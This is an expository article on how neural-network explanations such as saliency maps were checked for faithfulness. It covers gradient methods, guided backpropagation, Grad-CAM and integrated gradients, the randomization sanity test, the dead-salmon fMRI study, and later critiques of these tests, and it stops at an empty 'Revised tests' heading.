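# Untested explanations of neural networks: how they spread and how researchers corrected them

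## What it means to explain a neural network, and to test the explanation

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a long chain of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers in that chain until most of the outputs are right. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every one of these numbers, but reading them helps little in understanding how the network works. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) notes that the network often remains a black box because so many steps interact.

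Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. Since about 2012, it has produced heatmaps meant to show which part of a picture determined the label, scores meant to show which words in a sentence mattered, and lists of concepts that individual parts of a network supposedly represent. Researchers and users accepted several of these explanations for years before anyone ran an experiment that could have shown they were wrong.

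### Neurons, training and gradients

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which in software is just a small function. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed activation function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

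Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, give a toy case. For some picture, three neurons that respond to paws, a head of hair and a pair of legs have activations of 0.17, 0.76 and 0.98. A "human" neuron takes these in with weights of 0.2, 10 and 12.7 and a bias of −9, which makes 0.03 + 7.6 + 12.45 − 9, or about 11.1. A "dog" neuron has weights of 18, 0.05 and 0.05 and a bias of −5. Its total is about −1.9, so ReLU sets it to zero, and the network's answer is "human". (The totals in the notes differ a little, after a slip with the weights.)

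Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. The weights and biases of all the layers are the network's parameters. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, and their neurons are not labeled. Donner and colleagues warn that their "paw" neuron is a convenient fiction, because a network finds patterns in data and people afterwards perceive some of those patterns as features. Much of interpretability consists of adding labels like "paw" afterwards.

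Before training, a neural network has all its layers and connections but has learned nothing. Its weights are random, typically drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

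The same calculus works when the parameters are fixed and the input varies. The gradient of an output with respect to the input has one number per input, which measures how fast the output changes as that input changes slightly. For the "human" neuron these numbers are the weights, so raising the hair activation by 0.01 raises the output by 0.1. For the "dog" neuron they are all zero, because a tiny change leaves the total below zero, even though paws strongly affect whether that neuron becomes active. In an image network the gradient has a value for every pixel, so a researcher can display it as a heatmap. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that most saliency maps use some version of this gradient.

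### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers mean different things by explaining a network, and any of these explanations can look right but be wrong. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) distinguish explanations of behaviour (which inputs led to a given output) from explanations of what a network's activations represent and of the algorithm it carries out.

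Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out two terms that the field now uses to describe explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either without being the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce the sort of explanation people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's computation.

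*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) gives a small example of an explanation that predicts a model's output correctly but is based on the wrong input. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in all the available data. The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ is zero or more, and ignores x₁. The rule "it outputs 1 whenever x₁ is zero or more" always predicts the output correctly on this data, even though the model doesn't use x₁. The mistake matters a good deal if x₂ is a person's race and x₁ is something innocuous that tracks it, because the rule then hides the model's use of race.

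Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested this on people. They built a model from the records of about 32,000 defendants to predict who would flee or reoffend on bail, and made it use race and gender. Next, they generated if-then rules that left out both and used prior jail terms and missed court dates instead. The rules agreed with the model on 98.2% of held-out cases. Among law students shown the model itself, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those shown only the misleading rules. The trial had 41 participants in four groups, so each percentage comes from about ten people. The researchers also set out to mislead, so the result doesn't show how often explanations mislead by accident. But a misleading explanation can clearly still agree with a model's predictions, which was a standard measure of an explanation's quality at the time.

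Asking people whether an explanation seems right doesn't show whether it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. Explanations can also improve users' performance on a task without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately described how the model worked.

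### Ways to check an explanation

In the two-input example, one experiment is enough to show that the rule is wrong. When the model is given an artificial case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the rule predicts a 1 but the model returns a 0. Ordinary data could never reveal this error because it contains no such case. This kind of test is called an intervention. The researcher changes the part that the explanation identifies as important and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. With text, researchers usually do this by erasure, deleting either the words ranked highest by the explanation, which should change the output, or those ranked lowest, which should not.

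A related check is to use the explanation to predict the model's output in new cases. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim, people get an input and an explanation and must predict the output without access to the model. If the two correlated inputs vary together in every test case, the wrong rule will pass this check too.

Researchers can also build a model whose correct explanation they know in advance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes doing this with X-ray images by reassigning labels so that the medical signs become much less predictive, then adding a watermark that predicts the label. A model that still scores well must be using the watermark, and a heatmap that highlights something else is wrong. In an earlier experiment of this kind, explanations helped people notice a model's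 flaw. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to detect snow. At first, 10 of 27 people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations of individual predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

However, a heatmap can highlight the right thing for a reason that has little to do with the model. Comparing it with a trivial baseline can help reveal this. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark; in the second, half of each did; in the third, none did. The first network learned to rely on the watermark. Its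 score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Five popular heatmap methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for this network. But they gave it roughly as much, or more, for the other two networks, including the one trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, a simple formula that finds sharp outlines in a picture without using the network, produced similar maps.

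Giving the watermark some importance seems fair in all three cases, since a network may well react to a watermark it has never encountered, or may have to detect a meaningless one in order to discount it. But this still doesn't support the usual reading of the maps, because whether the watermark carried information about the label accounted for only 2 to 3% of the variation in its importance between the first two networks. Someone looking for a network that had learned the shortcut could hardly have found it from the heatmaps.

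Besides an edge filter, researchers can compare against a null model, a system that certainly lacks the mechanism in question. For a trained network, the natural choice is the same architecture with random weights, as it was before training. If a method returns an equally good explanation for the random network, the quality of the explanation is no evidence that the trained network learned the mechanism. To test whether one block of layers matters, a researcher can randomize only that block. A half-trained copy helps show when in training a mechanism appeared. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a family of such comparisons and takes its title from the best-known null model in neuroscience, a dead salmon.

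### The salmon in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. A typical scan divides the space into about 130,000 small boxes called voxels, and researchers run a statistical test on each one to see whether its signal changes during a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues applied this procedure to a salmon and presented the work in a 2009 poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They had bought the fish dead at a fish market an hour before the scan, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*.

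The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. (The poster reports 15 photographs; the 2010 paper by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, which has nearly the same title, reports 48, shown in 12 blocks with rests between.) They then compared the signal in each voxel during the photographs with the signal during rest, and kept the voxels with p < 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one when there is no real effect. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed. They included a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity and a smaller patch in the spinal column. If the subject had been a living person, this would have looked like a finding about how brains process emotion.

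The problem is the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, a test of a nonexistent effect will come out positive one time in twenty, so 1,000 such tests will produce about 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false positives. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in n tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is already 64% for 20 tests and almost 100% for 1,000. The salmon study used a much stricter threshold of 0.001, but its 8,064 tests would still produce about 8 false positives on average. The 16 it found could still be due to chance, because the signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, partly as a result of the smoothing done by standard software. This makes false positives cluster, so their total varies more than it would over independent tests.

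Statisticians have two main ways of correcting for this. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive across all the tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and keeps all results up to that rank. This procedure detects more real effects but also lets through some false ones. Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds of correction to the salmon data, using a family-wise method that accounts for the smoothness of the images. No voxels passed, even when they relaxed both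 limits from 0.05 to 0.25.

Every major fMRI package already included these corrections, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues found that corrections were used in 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage*, in 60% of those in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, and by 9 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session. They suspected that the other researchers did not want to risk losing their results, since a stricter threshold also discards some real effects. The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blogger, in *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credited it with changing how people in the field think about correction.

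In neural network research, failing to correct for multiple tests is one of the easier problems to fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomized. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Many correlations passed the uncorrected 5% threshold, and the researchers expected a correction to remove those. But a small classifier trained on the same random activations also did better than one would expect of a network that had learned nothing, which a correction for multiple tests can't fix. This is probably because a random network scrambles its input but preserves information about the words that a classifier can use. The signal is real, but it doesn't come from a learned mechanism, and only a comparison with the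 random network shows this. Interpretability researchers were late to adopt formal statistical tests based on such comparisons.

### When an explanation is untested

An explanation is untested if people believe it before anyone has run a check that could have refuted it. A page of sensible-looking heatmaps is not such a check, because whoever made the page could choose which pictures to include, and because, as Clark and colleagues found, an edge filter may produce similar pictures. Leavitt and Morcos, who argue for falsifiable hypotheses in interpretability in general, accept intuition as a starting point but object to stopping there.

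Calling an explanation untested therefore means that it was offered before it was checked. It may later prove right, wrong or, probably most often, partly right. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" because anything simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. The checks also have weaknesses. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, still describes the validation of such measures as open. A failed check is evidence against an explanation, but the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the check.

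## Saliency maps and the randomization test, 2013–2018

Between 2013 and 2017 researchers proposed several ways of making saliency maps for image classifiers. These heatmaps score each pixel by its supposed importance. Researchers mostly compared the methods by looking at the maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, made the maps again, and found that some of the best-looking ones hardly changed.

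### From gradient to heatmap

Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the picture matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply more filters to these feature maps, and the last layers combine the resulting feature maps into one score per class, such as "tabby cat".

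Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made their map from the gradient of one of these scores. They started with the easy case of a linear model, whose score for class c is

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

where I is the list of pixel values. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular picture I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, finds w in a single backward pass from the score down through the layers to the pixels. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so the map keeps the largest one in absolute size:

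M_ij = max over colours k of |w_ijk|

These maps take little compute to make, but they are speckled and hard to read. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues got cleaner maps by changing how the backward pass treats each ReLU. Suppose a ReLU received the total z on the forward pass and receives the value R from the layer above on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on if z was positive. The earlier DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), passes R on if R is positive. Guided backpropagation, the new method, passes R on only if both z and R are positive.

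| Method | Passes R on if | z = 2, R = 4 | z = 2, R = −3 | z = −1, R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | both | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to show which parts of a picture activate a chosen neuron, so they dropped the negative values, which come from neurons that lower the chosen neuron's activation. They acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient. They argued that the change made the resulting pictures sharper, and printed the pictures side by side to show this.

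Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. Their method averages the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions of each feature map Aᵏ, which gives one weight per feature map. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

For VGG-16, a standard image network, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 squares. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the grid to the size of the picture and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. They named the product Guided Grad-CAM.

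### How researchers judged the maps

One way to score a saliency map is to check whether it locates the object in the picture. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest and got 46.4% of the test pictures wrong, a respectable result for a network trained without boxes. The winner got 29.9% wrong. On a similar task, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient. But a map can score well on these tests by covering the object, whether or not the network relied on it. A faithful map for the husky classifier that had learned to detect snow would have highlighted the snow and scored badly.

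Selvaraju and colleagues also showed 43 crowd workers maps made for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph, and asked which object each map was for. The workers were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. In a second trial, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 with maps from AlexNet, a less accurate network, on pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 as more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The two networks have different architectures, so their maps could differ for reasons unrelated to what either had learned. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that both kinds of map reflect the quality of the network.

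Only one of their comparisons checked the maps against the network's behaviour. The researchers covered patches of 2,510 pictures, measured how much the class score changed, and compared the patches' ranking by that change with their ranking in each map. The correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the earlier methods, which was true by this measure, although a correlation of 0.25 is weak.

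Grad-CAM helped its developers find a flaw in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training pictures came from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hair, suggesting that the network relied on gender. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement is much better evidence of the flaw than the heatmaps alone, because it came from acting on what the maps appeared to show.

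### Axioms and integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) doubted that experiments could settle which maps were right. If deleting the highlighted pixels barely lowers the network's score, the map may be wrong, but the network may also be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in its training data. They could not think of an experiment that separated these causes, so they listed properties that any good method should have.

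The first is sensitivity. If an input differs from a neutral baseline in only one feature and the two outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule. Take the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but f is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2, and therefore x's score, is zero. The "dog" neuron in the earlier toy network had the same problem. Guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet also break the rule.

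Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). A program approximates the integral by adding up 20 to 300 gradients at evenly spaced points. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline.

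The second property, implementation invariance, requires that two networks get equal scores if they give equal outputs on every input. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) compute the same function with different wiring. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divide up the network's output layer by layer using their own rules instead of the gradient, do not. This property suits someone who wants to know how inputs affect outputs. It is less clearly right for someone who wants to know how the network computes those outputs, because that depends on the wiring.

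The method had axioms to support it, but the evidence for its first medical use came from visual inspection. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They proposed that specialists could use the maps to build trust in the network and to decide borderline cases. As evidence, they showed one photograph with the visible lesions marked and confirmed that the map highlighted them. The scores were positive around the rim of each lesion and negative inside, so they inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. That may be true, but a simple edge filter would also pick out the rims.

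Other medical researchers began using the maps around the same time. Adebayo and colleagues cite a system that used guided backpropagation to find shadows in ultrasound scans. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites studies that applied LRP to brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease or multiple sclerosis.

### Shifting every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether a map can change when nothing relevant to the prediction has changed. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network that takes the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. A first-layer neuron computes w · x + b, so adding a shift m to the input adds w · m to the total, and changing the bias to b − w · m cancels it. The two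 networks have the same weights and gradients, and always make the same predictions. Both were 98.3% accurate.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but a popular variant that multiplies the gradient by the input did not. If a pixel has gradient 5 and value 0.2, its score is 1; after the shift its value is −0.8 and its score is −4. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image in each encoding, but failed when it was all zeros. This failure is partly a matter of definition, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. Still, a user who left the baseline at zero without thinking about it would get a misleading result.

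A subtler shift defeated the black baseline too. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat, treated the drawing as the map they wanted, and solved for the shift that would produce it:

m = (desired map) ÷ (gradient) − x

Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with either baseline, and a version of LRP all showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Anyone looking at the map would notice the cat, but the researchers worried more about sound and text, where people can't check a map at a glance.

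Guided backpropagation passed this test because its map depends on the weights and on which neurons are active, and the shift changes neither. The test could not show whether the map would change with the weights.

### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test mainly on Inception v3, a large network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits. They tested the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of a picture.

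In the first version of the test, researchers replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, then randomized the next layer down as well, and so on to the bottom, making new maps after each step. Inception v3 took 17 steps. In the second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. A network with random top layers can no longer classify anything, so a map that explains its classifications should look quite different from the trained network's map.

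They measured how similar the maps were before and after randomization in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from least to most important, one using the original scores and the other ignoring plus and minus signs. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the local structure of two images, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

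Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, with maps that stayed almost the same whichever layers were random. In one case, Adebayo and colleagues gave an X-ray of a child's hand to a trained network that estimates age from bones and to a copy with fully random weights. The guided backpropagation maps from the two networks were virtually indistinguishable.

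Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. When the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. But the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible after several more steps, and similarity stayed high on measures that ignore signs. The outline remained because both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. For a linear model with weights w, integrated gradients gives (x − x′) × w for each pixel (the paper mistakenly prints w/2), so random weights produce a noisy copy of the picture. The effect is strongest for pictures like MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero and stay zero after multiplication.

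Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but its result also depended somewhat on the measure. Its SSIM scores for Inception v3 stayed high, close to those of guided backpropagation, possibly because its maps are blurry. Adebayo and colleagues still count it as sensitive to the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues next shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained new networks on them. The networks memorized the shuffled labels, matching over 95% of them, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Their maps should differ from maps made after normal training, since there was no real connection between pictures and labels to learn. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a lot, and Grad-CAM's broke up into separate patches. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated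 gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake those maps for legitimate ones.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector and found that the most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had failed the randomization test. They then used a minimal example, a single 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum, to show how a random network can outline edges. The gradient at a pixel in this example depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. At an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which changes the gradient and makes the edge visible in the map.

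### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had worked out mathematically what guided backpropagation does in a network with random weights (*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*). Their network had one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a final layer of class scores.

For each small patch y of the picture, the method adds up the filters w that respond to it, meaning those with w · y > 0. Random filters point in every direction, but the ones that respond all lie on the side facing y. When the method adds them up, their sideways parts cancel and what remains points towards y:

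average of w over responding filters ∝ y / |y|

Each patch of the map therefore reproduces the matching patch of the image, and together they reproduce the whole image. Choosing another class hardly changes the map. It changes the final weights, but the method keeps only the positive ones, which pick out a random selection of filters for either class. The plain gradient also keeps the negative final weights. These cancel the positive ones on average, so the map turns into noise, as it should for a network with random weights.

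Trained filters respond mostly to edges and certain patterns, so the map's copy of the photograph loses patches of plain background and keeps a clean outline of the object. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. It explains the clarity that made the maps attractive, and it means that most of that clarity comes from the photograph.

Nie and colleagues' experiments on VGG-16 agree with the theory. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was large for plain gradients and small for guided backpropagation. (Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed in 2016 that guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, which is why they multiplied them by Grad-CAM.) Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labeled it a busby,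 a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation map barely changed. When they randomized only the weights in the final dense layers, the guided backpropagation map stayed the same, but randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred it.

That last detail conflicts with the finding of Adebayo and colleagues that the maps survive randomization of any layer. Sixt and colleagues found the likely cause, a bug in the 2018 code that kept guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The same bug may have contributed to the bone X-ray result. Sixt and colleagues saw the same insensitivity to later layers with their own code, so the core of the finding holds. But guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, so "independent of the model" is too strong a description.

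### Methods that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues then showed that guided backpropagation shares its flaw with other methods that replace the gradient with a custom rule. They tested these methods on two large networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small one. The common forms of LRP failed, as did Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, PatternAttribution, DeconvNet and RectGrad.

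For several of these, the cause is a fact about multiplying matrices. Their rule passes back only positive contributions, so each layer amounts to a matrix Z with no negative entries, and the map is a long product of such matrices applied to a starting vector v that encodes the chosen class:

map = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every v in the same direction. For example, multiplying the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) once by the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6) gives (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60). After two multiplications they are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and after four they are (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433), so the choice of v barely affects the result. Since programs rescale a map before displaying it, the class and the later layers then have almost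 no influence on the picture, even though the last layer decides the prediction.

The maps that one form of LRP produced for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical. Across 200 pictures, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for the failing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, was the only custom rule to pass, and it failed when the researchers removed the mixing. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, the extra ReLU in its backward pass, which Nie and colleagues had analysed.

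Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that a saliency map of a brain scan might mark relevant tissue even if it doesn't depend on the network's later layers, because Alzheimer's disease affects the whole brain and simple local features may be enough to predict it, but researchers would have to show this separately.

More recent work has kept the finding but debated its meaning. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that such maps often look nearly identical after randomization, but proposes reading them as showing which information in the input the network uses, instead of a score for each pixel. This reading fits the way trained early layers filter out background, but less well with maps that stay the same when the decision changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for researchers, still gives guided backpropagation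 as its example of a method that fails the check.

### What the test proves

A saliency map that looks the same after researchers randomize a set of layers can't be evidence about what those layers learned. It therefore can't help researchers debug those layers or decide whether they learned the right cue.

A saliency method that fails the randomization test may still highlight important pixels. An edge detector, for example, may well outline a bird's beak that the network uses. The method's maps may also reflect the network's architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues note, or layers that weren't randomized, as guided backpropagation's maps do.

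Passing the randomization test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, which is necessary for explaining a trained network but not sufficient. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator and then drew noise would pass. The plain gradient also passes, but for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) it is zero whenever x is above 1, so it assigns no importance to the function's only input. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test as a first check before using a method, and said it was not a verdict on existing methods. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how to run and score it. They have since applied the same comparison with random weights to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features in language models.

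## Objections to the randomization test and trials with users, since 2019

The results of the randomization test depended on the choice of pictures, networks and similarity measures, and researchers began to question those choices in 2019. Others tested the maps by removing the highlighted pixels or by checking whether the maps helped people predict what a network would do.

### Pictures with only one object

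A picture in MNIST contains only a digit. Since even a random network preserves information about its input, a map that highlights the digit could be right for both the random network and the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that two matching maps may therefore reflect the pictures rather than the saliency method. They suspected the same of ImageNet, where most photographs have one centred object. The task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers make maps for.

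They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they paired small photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled each pair by the photograph from the espresso's group. They trained an existing network further on these pairs until it was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso, but it highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the network before the extra training. The plain gradient did the same. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both methods highlighted the object relevant to each network's task.

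Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, and their random networks had random weights in every layer. Their result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to a network's weights as a whole. This is consistent with Sixt and colleagues' finding that the method loses information about the later layers in particular. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores the model, but they worry that on suitable tasks so many methods will pass the test that it won't help anyone choose between them.

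Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the sanity checks on text in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* and found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly.

### Noisy maps and untouched layers

Guided backpropagation and LRP did badly on the randomization test, but they do well when researchers cover the highlighted parts of a picture. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, took the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's prediction score fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. (Several of these researchers had helped create LRP.)

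They traced part of the disagreement to SSIM, the similarity measure. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which counts as a perfect result in the randomization test. The gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so the plain gradient gets some of its good result for a bad reason.

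The other part comes from randomizing the top layers first. The lower layers are still trained, and if they don't respond to a patch of lake behind a fish, no later layer can. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the top layers are randomized. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose the lower layers produce two groups with the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as strong. Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one once the next layer's weights are random.

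Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The network still scored the classes in much the same way, so a faithful map should have changed little.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that covering parts of a picture is also an imperfect test. Their comparison also gives little evidence that guided backpropagation explains why a network chose "cat" over "dog", since an outline of the main object could do well whatever the class.

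### Revised tests

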